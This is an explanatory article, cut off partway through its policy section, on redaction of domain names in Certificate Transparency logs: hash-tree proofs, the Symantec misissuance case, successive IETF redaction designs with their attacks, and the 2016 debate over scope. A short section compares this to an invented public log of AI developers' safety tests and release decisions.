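# Redaction in Certificate Transparency logs and confidentiality in public logs of AI safety records

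## What certificate logs record and what an AI safety log would record

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs of the digital certificates that secure websites. Anyone can read the logs, and nobody, including the organisations that run them, can remove or alter an entry without leaving evidence. Between 2014 and 2017, the companies that issue certificates argued with browser makers over whether to allow redaction of private server names. Redaction means leaving part of a record out of its public version while showing that something is missing. In practice, the browser makers refused to allow it. A public log of AI companies' safety tests and release decisions would raise the same question, because the companies consider some of the details hazardous or commercially valuable.

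### Certificates, and how the logs expose bad ones

A certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. The site's owner keeps the matching private key, which is needed to complete an encrypted connection under the certificate. A company called a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to put a random value in the domain's public address records. Browsers come with a list of CAs and accept any certificate whose signature traces back to one of them.

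The system is weak because any CA on the list can vouch for any domain. Suppose an attacker breaks into a careless CA and gets it to sign a certificate tying example.com to the attacker's own key. If the attacker can also get between the site and its visitors, perhaps by running the café's wireless network, a visitor's browser will find a valid signature from a CA it trusts and show no warning. The connection is encrypted, but the attacker is at the other end reading the passwords. The owner of example.com notices nothing, because the false certificate never touches the owner's servers.

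Before CT, browser makers relied mostly on accredited auditors, who tended to examine a CA's procedures and track record and could miss individual bad certificates for a long time. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency* page, the system was introduced in 2013 in response to a run of CA failures, including the 2011 breach of the Dutch company DigiNotar. Three Google engineers set out the protocol in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). It puts a public log between the CA and the browser.

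The CA first signs a precertificate, a statement of the certificate it intends to issue. The precertificate has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. According to the Certificate Transparency project's step-by-step guide, this step is needed because the final certificate must contain a receipt from the log, and the log can't issue a receipt until the CA has submitted something. Laurie and colleagues treat the precertificate as binding, so a CA that signs a wrong one is as much at fault as if it had issued the certificate.

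The CA then sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log checks that the signature leads back to a known CA and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. Proof that the entry had been added would be stronger than a promise, but sites would have to wait for it. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that a wait of up to a day would be an emergency for a live site whose certificate had just expired.

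The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, and the browser checks for them on every visit. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs SCTs from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs them from three. In both cases, the logs must have at least two different operators. Chrome rejects a certificate that doesn't meet these requirements. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required CAs to log every precertificate before they issue the final certificate.

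Logging certificates is useful only if someone reads the logs. A monitor is anyone who reads them to look for certificates that should not exist. The owner of example.com, or a service working for the owner, collects the new entries, searches them for the name, and complains to the CA about any certificate that nobody ordered. Logging does not prevent a false certificate from being issued, but Chrome will not accept the certificate unless a public log has promised to include it. The owner is the one party sure to recognise the certificate as false, and can find it in the log only if the name is readable.

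### A log of four entries

The promise that nobody can quietly rewrite the record rests on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text: change a comma and the fingerprint changes, and nobody can compute the text back from it. CT logs use a hash function called SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes long, and arrange the hashes in a tree. Here is a log with four entries, adapted from an example that Laurie and colleagues give:

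```
            root
           /    \
         AB      CD
        /  \    /  \
       A    B  C    D
       |    |  |    |
       1    2  3    4
```

A is the hash of entry 1, B the hash of entry 2, and so on. AB is the hash of A and B joined, CD the hash of C and D joined, and the root the hash of AB and CD joined. (Before hashing, the log puts a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.) The log's operator signs the root and publishes it. If the operator later tampers with entry 3, C changes, which changes CD and then the root, so the root no longer matches the signed one.

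An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the log supplies two hashes, D and AB, so the person checking doesn't need to see entries 1, 2 or 4. That person hashes entry 3 to get C, hashes C and D together to get CD, hashes AB and CD together, and compares the result with the signed root.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a monitor saved the root, AB, when the log held only entries 1 and 2. The log now supplies CD, and the monitor hashes the saved AB together with it. If the result equals the new signed root, the log has only grown, which is what "append-only" means. If the operator had altered entry 1 in the meantime, the operator could not find a replacement for CD that produced the new root without breaking the hash function.

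Both kinds of proof stay small as the log grows. For a log of *n* entries, a consistency proof takes at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. According to the Certificate Transparency home page, about 2.56 billion certificates have been logged since 2013. If a single log held them all, a consistency proof would need at most 33 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

The only remaining way for a dishonest operator to cheat is to keep two different logs and show each to a different audience. Each log would pass its own checks, but readers can catch the deception by comparing the signed roots they have received, since an honest log has only one root for any given number of entries.

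Neither proof shows whether an entry is true. A log keeps fraudulent certificates as well as honest ones, and a domain's owner needs it to, in order to detect the fraud.

### The Symantec test certificates

Chrome at first required logging only for Extended Validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the organisation's legal identity. The rule took effect on 1 January 2015 and, within the year, exposed certificates that a large CA had issued improperly.

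On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, signed a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. Google found it in the logs. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that the precertificate came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for one day, and that Google had no reason to believe its users were at risk.

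Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, covering five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google had then found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec audited itself again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates across 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, later dated the practice from 2009 to 2015 and recorded that Symantec had not validated the domains.

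Symantec insisted that the risk was minimal, SecurityWeek reported. It may have been right about that, since none of these accounts describes an attack that used one of the certificates. But Google's case for more logging did not depend on an attack. Symantec had looked for its own mistakes and missed most of them, while outsiders using a public record found some almost at once. That record was incomplete because ordinary certificates did not have to be logged. Sleevi argued that logging those too would have given much greater insight into the problem and might have exposed it sooner.

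Google required all certificates that Symantec issued from 1 June 2016 to meet Chrome's logging policy, or they could trigger browser warnings. A Symantec email told customers that the rule covered "all SSL/TLS certificates". Stradling (2016), in *Symantec claim*, complained on a public mailing list that this was misleading. Stradling worked for the rival CA Comodo and knew of only one other company, the Chinese CA CNNIC, under a similar order. Sleevi confirmed that the June date applied only to Symantec. Google's *Certificate Transparency* documentation gives 30 April 2018 as the date after which every new publicly trusted certificate, from any CA, had to be logged.

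Before the rule, a Symantec customer with a server called secret.example.com could buy an ordinary certificate and expect that nobody would log it. From June 2016 the customer had to publish the certificate's full contents, including the server name, or Chrome would reject it. Ayer's *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* lists two kinds of names that such customers had reason to keep private: the names of internal servers, and public names that could reveal a product launch or an acquisition too early. Engineers had already drafted ways to mask part of a name in the log, and some customers now wanted to use them.

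### An entry in an AI safety log

A hash tree works the same way whatever its entries contain. In a safety log, the entries would record steps in an AI developer's safety process, such as test results and release decisions. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document listing the dangers they test for and how they will respond to given results. Each log entry would record one application of such a framework. The following example, including its developer and model, is invented.

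| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 October 2026 |
| Model identifier | R-7, build 318 |
| Framework version and rule applied | Version 3.2, rule 5: a model that scores 60 or more may be released only with safeguards |
| Test name | Laboratory fault-finding (biology) |
| Score | 64 (scale 0 to 100, threshold 60) |
| Test method and prompts | 120 questions about failed laboratory procedures, full text attached; two biologists grade each answer |
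| Decision | Release with safeguards (the alternatives were release and hold) |
| Approver | Head of safety |
| Recorded dissent | One reviewer preferred to hold, because nobody had tested the safeguards in any language but English |

A higher score here means the model could give more help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Safeguards might be filters that block certain requests.

If the decision read "release" next to a score of 64, a monitor could see from the entry that the developer had broken its own rule. If the developer raised the threshold to 70 the following spring, the October entry would still show that it was 60 when R-7 went out. If the developer released build 319 without an entry, a monitor could also notice the omission, at least if it knew that the build existed.

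The monitor could not tell whether 64 was the real score. A certificate log holds the object that could cause harm, a certificate that a browser would accept, and the domain owner knows whether anyone ordered it. A safety log would hold a report about something that happened inside a company, and no outsider would know firsthand whether the report was accurate. The most helpful field would be the test method and prompts, since another laboratory could use it to repeat the test, but developers would be least willing to publish that field.

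Chrome enforces certificate logging by rejecting certificates without signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). No software does the same for AI models that lack a log entry, so a regulator or large customers would have to make logging a condition of doing business.

A search in December 2026 found no developer or regulator running a public log of this kind, though an obscure one could exist. Governments have introduced partial alternatives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's Senate Bill 53 requires companies to disclose their risk practices and the evidence behind them, and empowers public bodies to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. All three impose duties to disclose and report, but do not include an append-only record. The Cato Institute has criticised a White House evaluation scheme because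 it is voluntary only in name, is limited to invited participants and does not disclose its results.

Developers publish long safety documents when they release models, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds the claims in them too general for anyone to confirm or refute. A log could have the same problem, because a hash tree preserves a vague claim without making it more specific. The R-7 entry therefore gives a number, a threshold and a named rule. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, adds that outsiders cannot confirm that the system a laboratory tested is the one they are using, or that the transcript of the tests is complete. A model identifier in a log would help with the first problem only if users could match it to the model they are using.

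Researchers have used CT's mechanisms for related purposes. *Right to History* (2026) applies them to the actions that AI agents take on a computer, so the resulting record covers what a model did but not why a company released it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes durable records of individual policy decisions made while an AI system runs. Its design has no public log service, and the paper calls the result local evidence.

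Anthropic runs the closest existing system to an AI safety log. The company uses its Claude models to find security flaws in other people's software, and its public dashboard includes a ledger with one hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* page, each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of the finding's details. When the company later publishes those details, anyone can hash them and check that the result matches the ledger. The ledger does not include Anthropic's own safety tests or release decisions.

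## How domain names were to be hidden in the logs

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, began working on CT soon after Google launched it. In April 2014 its working group published the first draft of a second version of CT that let CAs hide parts of a domain name. The drafts repeatedly used the example top.secret.example.com, which has two private labels (the parts between dots) in front of the registered domain.

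Ordinary certificates could already hide part of a name. A browser accepts a certificate for \*.example.com on the server topsecret.example.com, so the log shows an asterisk instead of "topsecret". But an asterisk stands for exactly one label, the leftmost. A certificate for \*.example.com does not work on top.secret.example.com, and one for \*.secret.example.com works but publishes the word "secret". The rules for Extended Validation certificates also forbid asterisks. Laurie and colleagues therefore looked for something more flexible, and over three years engineers proposed the following entries for top.secret.example.com, where H stands for a hash and C for a commitment, a related tool explained below.

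| Design | Date | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker | April 2014 | (PRIVATE).example.com |
| Question marks | By March 2016 | ?.?.example.com |
| Hashes with a public salt | July 2016 | H(key identifier, top).H(key identifier, secret).example.com |
| Hashes with a secret salt | By August 2016 | H(salt, top).H(salt, secret).example.com |
| Commitment to the hidden part | March 2017 | C(top.secret), example.com |
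| Name-constrained intermediate | April 2014 | An issuer limited to example.com |

### Markers in place of labels

Under the April 2014 draft, a CA could replace the leftmost labels of a domain name in the precertificate with "(PRIVATE)". Everything else stayed readable, including the CA's name, the dates, the public key and the serial number, which the CA assigns to each certificate and uses to revoke it.

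Redaction makes more work for the browser. An SCT is the log's signature over the contents of the precertificate, but the browser receives only the final certificate. It has to rebuild the logged contents exactly, because one wrong character makes the signature check fail. To do this, it has to strip out the SCTs and, if the name was redacted, also know how many labels the CA replaced.

Stradling (2014), in *Masking of private subdomains*, described how a browser would check the signature if the certificate didn't state how many labels were hidden. The browser would try top.secret.example.com, then (PRIVATE).secret.example.com, then (PRIVATE).example.com, then (PRIVATE).com. Many certificates cover several names, and the browser would have to try every combination. Ten names with four possibilities each would require 4¹⁰, or just over a million, attempts. Stradling proposed listing the number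 of hidden labels for each name in the final certificate. For top.secret.example.com the number is 2, so the browser replaces the first two labels with (PRIVATE), deletes the SCTs and the list of counts, and checks the signature once.

By March 2016, Laurie and colleagues had changed the marker to one question mark per hidden label, so a reader of the log could see how many labels were hidden. A CA that hid one label also had to hide every label to its left, so ?.?.example.com was allowed but top.?.example.com was not. Asterisks stayed visible, so \*.top.secret.example.com became \*.?.?.example.com.

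A monitor reading such an entry learns that a particular CA intends to issue a certificate for a name two levels below example.com. In the exchange with Stradling, Rick Andrews of Symantec thought this was enough. The monitor would pass the serial number to the owner of example.com, who would look it up in a list of known certificates. That works if the owner's list is complete. If the number is missing from it, the owner knows something is wrong but not which server an attacker could impersonate.

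The final certificate contains the full name, so it has to stay out of the logs. In September 2014 Stephen Kent suggested logging in two steps, with the CA submitting the serial number only in the second. Stradling (2014), in *redacted names and my proposal*, replied that a second step gained nothing, because logging the final certificate would publish the hidden name and the CA had to submit the serial number before issuance. Otherwise, he argued, nobody could be sure of being able to revoke the certificate.

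### One log entry, several certificates

Each question mark in a precertificate stands for one hidden label of a domain name, so a reader can tell how many labels are hidden but not what they are. Several final certificates can therefore match the same precertificate, which is known as the binding problem.

Suppose a contractor runs test.lab.example.com and properly obtains a certificate for it. The log shows ?.?.example.com, and the owner of example.com recognises the serial number. A dishonest CA then signs a second certificate for mail.pay.example.com with the same serial number, dates and public key. A browser that receives this certificate replaces the first two labels with question marks and gets exactly the contents that the log signed, so the SCT is valid. The contractor, who holds the matching private key, can impersonate the payroll mail server, and the owner sees only the expected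 entry in the log.

With the older "(PRIVATE)" marker, the CA could even vary the number of labels. The IETF's March 2017 slides on the *State of Redaction* list the problem among the drawbacks of the May 2016 draft. The attack needs a CA that is dishonest or has lost control of its signing key, but CT is meant to catch such CAs.

Kent's two-step procedure had a related weakness, because the CA could later fill in anything that the log's signature did not cover. A message in the thread *Precertificate format* (2014) described a CA that obtains the log's first promise before fixing a serial number, logs one certificate, and revokes it when asked. The CA then attacks a user with a second copy that has a different serial number.

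### Hashing the labels

A hash closes the gap because it changes whenever the label changes. Peter Bowen suggested early on, in *Angle brackets in the PRIVATE option (Ticket #1)*, that a CA replace the hidden part with a short checksum, turning mail.corp.example.com into +6f993bb2.example.com. The checksum, CRC-32, was a weak choice because it was designed to catch accidental errors and has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A dishonest CA could easily find a second name with the same checksum.

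The July 2016 draft by Laurie and colleagues used a proper hash function. Leaving out some bytes that record lengths, the rule was:

REDACT(label) = "?" ‖ Base32(function number ‖ H(key identifier ‖ label))

The sign ‖ means "joined to". The key identifier is a short value that identifies the certificate's public key. The browser uses the function number to determine which hash function the CA used, and Base32 turns the result into letters and digits. With SHA-256, "top" and "secret" each become a question mark followed by 53 characters, so the entry doesn't show how long the hidden labels are. A CA could now hide any label, even one in the middle of a name, unless the label was an asterisk.

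In August 2016, Stradling and Eran Messeri, a Google engineer, moved this scheme into its own draft, *Domain Label Redaction* (Stradling and Messeri, 2016). Under the draft, the final certificate carries two lists of names. The usual list, subjectAltName, gives top.secret.example.com in full, while redactedSubjectAltName gives the hashed version. Of these two lists, the precertificate contains only the hashed one.

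The browser first checks that the lists have the same number of entries in the same order, and that each pair of names has the same number of labels. It then checks that "example" and "com" are identical in both lists, and that "top" and "secret" produce the hashes in the redacted list. If everything matches, the browser deletes the full list, rebuilds the rest of the precertificate as usual, and checks the log's signature. In the contractor's case, "mail" and "pay" would not match the hashes for "test" and "lab", so the browser would not treat the certificate as properly logged.

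Including both lists also simplified the browser's work. It had to compare the two lists and remove one, whereas the question-mark design required it to take the certificate apart, rewrite the names and reassemble it.

A CA could still hide too much by hashing "example" as well. The log would then show only a name ending in .com, and the owner of example.com would have no reason to look at it. Stradling and Messeri expected monitors to treat such entries as possible misissuance, and would have let browsers reject them. They treated .co.uk and other endings under which the public registers names the same way as .com.

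### The dictionary attack

An attacker can't reverse a hash function but can still use it to test guesses. They take a list of likely labels, hash each one in the same way as the CA, and compare the results with the log entry. A match reveals the hidden label. The amount of computation needed for this dictionary attack depends on how many labels are plausible.

In response to the July 2016 draft, James Manger pointed out on the working group's mailing list that an attacker could recover a hidden label by hashing guesses until one matched. Manger gave the example of a company that uses eight-digit customer numbers as labels. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second can try all 100 million numbers in ten seconds, and the attacker then knows which customer the certificate was for.

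Labels that are ordinary words are even easier to guess. The draft hashed each label separately, so an attacker with a list of 10,000 common server names could find both "top" and "secret", if they were on the list, with at most 20,000 hashes. If the CA had hashed "top.secret" as one piece, the attacker would have had to try up to 100 million pairs, which would still take only ten seconds.

The usual defence against guessing is a salt, a random value that the CA adds to the label before hashing. How much it helps depends on who can see it. Messeri, in *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis*, set out three versions for top.secret.example.com:

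- Without a salt, "secret" has the same hash in every certificate on the internet. An attacker can hash a large dictionary once and look up every log entry in it.
- With a salt in the precertificate, each certificate has different hashes, so the attacker has to start again for each one. But the salt is in the log next to the hash, and starting again costs seconds.
- With a salt only in the final certificate, a reader of the log doesn't have the value needed to test a guess.

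The July 2016 draft in effect used the key identifier as a salt. The identifier varies from one public key to another, but it is public because it appears in the precertificate, so Manger's attack works.

Manger also asked whether the group might want a dictionary attack to work. The owner of example.com has a list of its own servers, which is a much better dictionary than any outsider has. If the owner found an unexpected log entry, it could hash every name on the list with the key identifier and learn which server the certificate covered. Stradling and Messeri gave this as a reason for hashing the labels at all. An owner with long, unpredictable labels could test them while outsiders could not. Owners with guessable labels got very little protection, and the draft warned them of "a thin layer of obfuscation".

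### A salt outside the log

Andrew Ayer proposed the alternative that Manger also favoured. The CA picks a random salt, logs a hash of the salt plus each label, and puts the salt in the final certificate but not in the precertificate. The browser reads the salt from the final certificate, hashes "top" and "secret" with it, and compares the results with the logged hashes.

To test the guess "secret", someone with only the log entry would also have to guess the salt. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take roughly 10¹⁹ years. The size of the dictionary therefore no longer matters much, and the eight-digit customer numbers are as safe as any other label.

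The CA, the owner who ordered the certificate and everyone who connects to the server still have the salt. The owner lacks it in the case that matters most, when an entry appears for a certificate that the owner didn't order. The salt is then inside a certificate held by the CA and perhaps an attacker, so the owner can't test its own server names against the entry. It has to ask the CA, the party under suspicion, to open the entry by revealing the salt and the name so that the owner can check them against the hash.

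Stradling and Messeri's 2016 draft contained a note to weigh Ayer's secret salt against the owner's ability to test names. The January 2017 revision repeated the note, and the draft expired that July with the choice still unresolved.

Neither kind of salt protects the name once the final certificate is disclosed. Anyone who connects to the server could submit its certificate to a log, which would make the full name permanently public. CT's own checks could also leak the name. The December 2015 ticket *SCT Feedback doesn't account for privacy-sensitive EE certs* concerned a companion draft on how browsers would report the SCTs they saw. The reports had to include the site's certificate, which would reveal any name the CA had hidden from the log.

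Stradling and Messeri thought redaction could do little alone, as their advice to domain owners shows. They advised owners to keep private labels out of the public address records, choose labels that nobody could predict, and avoid publicly trusted certificates for private servers. Owners who followed the last recommendation would not need redaction.

### The proposals of March 2017

Two groups then tried to achieve both secrecy and binding. The cryptographic tool for this is a commitment, a published value that fixes a text without revealing it. A commitment is hiding if nobody can feasibly work out the text from it, and binding if nobody can feasibly open it as a different text. A simple example is a hash of a label plus a long secret salt.

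Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017), in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, built a complete scheme on commitments. For top.secret.example.com it would run as follows:

1. The owner splits the name into a public part, D = example.com, and a private part, d = top.secret. The owner picks a random value r and computes a commitment C from d and r.
2. The owner sends all four values to the CA, which recomputes C to check it.
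3. The CA puts only D and C in the precertificate. The log records them and returns an SCT that covers them.
4. The CA puts d and r in the final certificate.
5. A visitor's browser checks the certificate and the SCT, then uses d and r to check C.

This is essentially Ayer's salt in the final certificate, except that the owner chooses the random value and commits to the hidden part as a whole. The paper adds an account of whom the scheme protects against. Outsiders can learn from the log only that a name ends in example.com. A CA cannot reuse an SCT for another name, because it would have to open the commitment C as something other than top.secret. Owners cannot frame an honest log, because every genuine SCT carries the log's signature. Anyone who holds d and r can still audit the log.

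Eskandarian and colleagues relied on counting to find fraudulent certificates. If the owner of example.com tells its monitor to expect twelve certificates and the log shows thirteen, either one is fraudulent or someone has miscounted. The count has to include renewals, because each renewal adds an entry. The owner can also identify the thirteenth entry, because it made the other twelve commitments itself, but it can't read the domain name hidden in that entry.

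Two weeks later, Bowen and Tarah Wheeler of Symantec made the second proposal, which they called a precertificate transformation. The CA would hash the hidden labels together with a random key, leave the key blank in the precertificate, and include it in the final certificate. A browser could then confirm that the final certificate matched the precertificate. The scheme also covered numerical internet addresses, which Stradling and Messeri's hashing did not.

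Bowen's list of requirements for any such scheme appears in the IETF slides. One was that anyone with a precertificate and its final certificate should be able to confirm that no other certificate fits that precertificate. Another was that such a pair should not help anyone reconstruct other certificates from their precertificates. The second requirement rules out reusing a salt. If a CA used one salt for all of example.com's servers, an attacker could read the salt from the certificate of a public web server and run Manger's attack on all the private ones.

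Ayer agreed that the transformation solved the binding problem, but objected that browsers would have to decode the certificate, rewrite the names and encode it again, as with the question marks. The working group had abandoned that approach the previous summer because of the work it required of browsers. Bowen accepted the criticism and promised a revision. Messeri (2017) quotes the exchange in *Proposal to modularize pre certificate transformation*. The commitment scheme was simpler for browsers to check, but a domain owner still needed a CA's cooperation to read an entry it didn't recognise.

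### Logging only the issuer

The remaining design, present from April 2014, avoided hashes by keeping the server's certificate out of the log. CAs rarely sign website certificates with their main key. They use it to sign a certificate for an intermediate CA, which then signs the certificates for websites. A CA can create a name-constrained intermediate by limiting it to certain domains, and browsers reject any certificate it signs for other domains.

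Under the drafts, a CA could log an intermediate limited to a domain such as example.com instead of logging every certificate the intermediate signed. The intermediate's certificate had to carry a mark explicitly allowing this. It also had to list at least one permitted domain and exclude all numerical internet addresses, because a limit on domain names alone would still let the intermediate sign certificates for any such address.

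The log then contains no entry for top.secret.example.com, not even one with question marks in place of the hidden labels. The server presents an SCT for the intermediate, and the browser compares it with both the server's certificate and the eligible intermediates above it before deciding whether the SCT is valid. An attacker cannot test guesses against the log, because it contains no hash of the name. The method can also hide kinds of identifiers that the label-hashing scheme could not.

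A monitor can tell the owner of example.com that an intermediate for the domain exists, which should alarm an owner who never ordered one. The intermediate can then sign any number of certificates for names under example.com without a new log entry, so the log does not help the owner find them. If someone steals the intermediate's signing key, they can use it to issue false certificates only for names under example.com, but the owner cannot tell how many they have issued.

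## The arguments for and against hiding domain names

By early 2016 engineers knew several ways to hide a domain name in a log, but Chrome, the only browser that checked the logs, had not decided whether to accept ordinary certificates logged with hidden names. Symantec's customers needed an answer before 1 June, when Chrome would begin requiring the company to log all its certificates. On 31 March Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team raised the question on a public mailing list.

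Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, offered three options: no redaction, redaction without limits, or redaction down to a fixed depth in the name. Unlimited redaction was unacceptable because it would let a CA hide the registered domain too. By 26 April, sixteen other people had joined the discussion, including employees of CAs and browser makers. They argued about whether to allow redaction at all, and about three conditions for it: how much of a name a CA could hide (scope), how anyone would know the owner had agreed (consent), and what owners could do about a redacted entry they did not expect (recourse).

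### Why companies wanted private names

Most of the demand for redaction came through Symantec. Michael Klieman of Symantec explained that large companies often use the same CAs for internal and public sites because a single process is simpler to run and leaves less room for error. His colleague Sanjay Modi said customers wanted to hide employee websites, test systems set up to the same standards as live ones, and sometimes whatever company policy said was private. Nick Lamb, writing as an individual, had asked for evidence that full logging had caused problems, but neither Symantec employee described a leaked name that had done any damage.

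Peter Bowen made a better argument, that owners should not have to expose more of their domain names than they otherwise would just to get encryption. The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into internet addresses, mostly lets them avoid that exposure. Anyone can look up the address of mail.example.com, but few servers will give strangers the full list of names under example.com, and engineers had extended DNS partly to make such lists harder to compile. Many companies also keep separate internal and public records, so that intranet.example.com exists only on the office network. Full logging would publish that name anyway. Bowen feared that some owners would respond by leaving the server unencrypted.

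A company could instead run its own private CA for internal servers. Bowen replied that employees bring their own phones and laptops, that small businesses lack the staff to configure them, and that many applications carry their own list of trusted CAs. Bowen also knew of very large networks, shared by several organisations and physically cut off from the internet, that used public CAs because ordinary devices already trusted them. The public seems to have little to gain from reading the names of those servers.

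Richard Salz compared full logging to publishing every name and phone number in the world, and asked whether a few bad or incompetent parties justified it. Sleevi had conceded part of the point in the opening message, acknowledging that DNS lets an owner set the rules for everything below its domain and that a browser maker that forced owners to publish every label would be overriding their rules.

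In November 2017 Gervase Markham of Mozilla started a wiki page to collect arguments for and against redaction, and people on both sides edited it. Markham (2017), in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, called it incomplete because it drew only on recent messages. According to Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a full log could show an attacker how a company's network is laid out and give away product launches. Makers of cars, cameras and baby monitors also worried that if they put a device's identity number or location in its certificate, the log would give attackers a list of machines to take over or knock offline. Ito and Ramirez (2018), in *Use of Name Redaction for Mass Devices*, proposed a form of redaction for this market.

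Redaction would not have solved all of these problems. Each redacted certificate still gets its own log entry, so a competitor could count the entries to estimate how many devices a manufacturer had shipped, which some manufacturers had hoped to conceal. Redaction also leaves the registered domain readable. Mozilla's page gives the example of a company called Contoso that plans to launch a product at a new address, example.com. The log would show Contoso's own CA issuing a certificate for example.com, which would reveal the launch no matter how many labels the CA hid.

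Hiding network layout is a better reason for redaction, though people disagreed about its value. Server names leak in other ways, for instance when someone tries likely names against DNS, but that takes more work than reading the log. The Chrome team thought connected devices should use separate CAs, because devices that rarely get updates hold back security improvements for everyone else.

### Who would pay for the privacy

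Jacob Hoffman-Andrews argued that redaction would let companies get cheap, widely trusted certificates while keeping their server names secret, and would give CAs a product to sell them. The public would get nothing, and the logging system would become more complicated and harder to enforce. He spoke for Let's Encrypt, a CA that had by then issued 1.5 million certificates and voluntarily logged them all. Let's Encrypt would not redact even if the standard allowed it.

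Part of the burden of redaction was the extra code it required in browsers, monitors and CAs. Matt Palmer thought the benefit to a small group of certificate holders was far too small to justify that burden. Lamb expected CAs to get the rules wrong, plead that the rules were difficult, and then keep breaking them to avoid disappointing customers. Lamb also compared companies that wanted the public system changed for their private networks to a soccer team asking Wimbledon to enlarge its tennis courts.

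Eric Mill, who worked for the US government but was not speaking for it, expected IT departments in large organisations to turn on redaction everywhere and never think about it again. An organisation's central security staff would then no longer see what its own departments were doing. Mill's evidence was a single case, in which the one federal agency Mill knew to be aware of Censys, a service that scans the internet, had opted out of it.

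Redaction would also make it harder for outsiders to help. A researcher who notices a certificate for www.google.com from an unusual CA can warn Google, but an entry for ?.google.com gives the researcher much less information. Full names also let people search the log for sites that imitate a bank's login page.

Rick Andrews of Symantec gave the best answer to this objection, which he added to Mozilla's summary in late 2017, according to the page's edit history. He argued that redaction would hide a few labels and leave every other field readable, so monitors could still catch nearly all the technical violations they already caught. That is probably right about most violations, but not about those in the names. Several CAs had issued certificates for names containing spaces or other forbidden characters, and nobody could have spotted those behind a redacted label.

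Klieman argued that redaction affected only the organisation that chose it. Sleevi agreed that redaction would be no problem if only domain owners controlled it. But the CA writes the log entry, and a dishonest or careless CA could redact a certificate even if the domain's owner had never asked for redaction, or had never asked for a certificate at all. Both sides then had to say what rules would prevent that.

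### Scope: how much of the name to hide

Sleevi proposed limiting redaction so that the part of a domain name known as eTLD+2 must stay readable. An effective top-level domain (eTLD) is an ending under which the public can register names, such as .com or .co.uk. Adding one label gives the registered domain, such as example.com (eTLD+1), and adding another gives a name such as secret.example.com (eTLD+2).

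| Server | Log entry if eTLD+1 must stay readable | Log entry if eTLD+2 must stay readable |
|---|---|---|
| secret.example.com | ?.example.com | secret.example.com |
| top.secret.example.com | ?.?.example.com | ?.secret.example.com |

Sleevi preferred eTLD+2 to reduce false alarms. Suppose the owner of example.com runs www.example.com itself and always uses the same CA for it. A contractor serves images from cdn.example.com and a marketing agency runs demo.example.com, each using whatever CA it likes. If a certificate for ?.example.com from an unfamiliar CA appears in the log, it may be the agency's new certificate or a forged one for the main website, so the owner's monitor has to raise an alarm. The owner must then prove its identity to a CA it may never have dealt with and ask for the full certificate. If the certificate turns out to be harmless, the owner must also tell the monitor to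 ignore the entry, and an owner who has to do all this every week will stop checking the alarms.

Under eTLD+2, a company that wanted secrecy would have to move its private servers into a zone such as internal.example.com. An entry for ?.internal.example.com could not be for the main website, so the monitor watching www.example.com could ignore it.

Symantec objected that eTLD+2 would not help most of the customers concerned. According to Modi, most of the domains whose owners had opted out of logging followed the pattern secret.example.com, and it would leave those names visible unless the owners renamed their servers. Klieman predicted that the renaming would delay CT, just as slow customers had delayed earlier changes to certificates. Sleevi answered that the burden was intentional, because if hiding names took effort, only companies that cared about it would do it, and CAs could not make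 it the default.

Andrew Ayer, who supported redaction, thought the eTLD+2 rule was arbitrary. If a division of a company used sub.example.com and hired a contractor to run mail.sub.example.com, an entry for ?.sub.example.com would set off the same false alarm in the division's monitor. Sleevi replied that this was "absolutely correct." The rule prevented these false alarms at the top level of a company's names but still allowed them one level down.

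Bowen argued that forbidding ?.example.com would push companies towards wildcard certificates for \*.example.com, which they could already get. A wildcard reveals no more in the log and is more dangerous, because anyone who steals its key can impersonate every server one level below example.com. Sleevi accepted that some companies would choose wildcards, but preferred that they weaken their own security rather than everybody's. Lamb added that an employee allowed to get a certificate only for staging1.example.com should not be able to get a wildcard, but could get a certificate for www.example.com and hide its name in the log as ?.example.com.

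Adam Langley suggested a list of common labels, such as "www" and "mail", that CAs would be forbidden to hide. But outsiders could not check whether a CA had obeyed, since the label would be hidden. Håvard Molland of Opera wanted browsers to accept redacted certificates only from addresses reserved for private networks, which would have kept those certificates off the public internet. But some companies use public addresses on their internal networks, and a server with both kinds of address might work or fail depending on which one the browser reached.

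### Consent: how anyone would know that the owner had agreed

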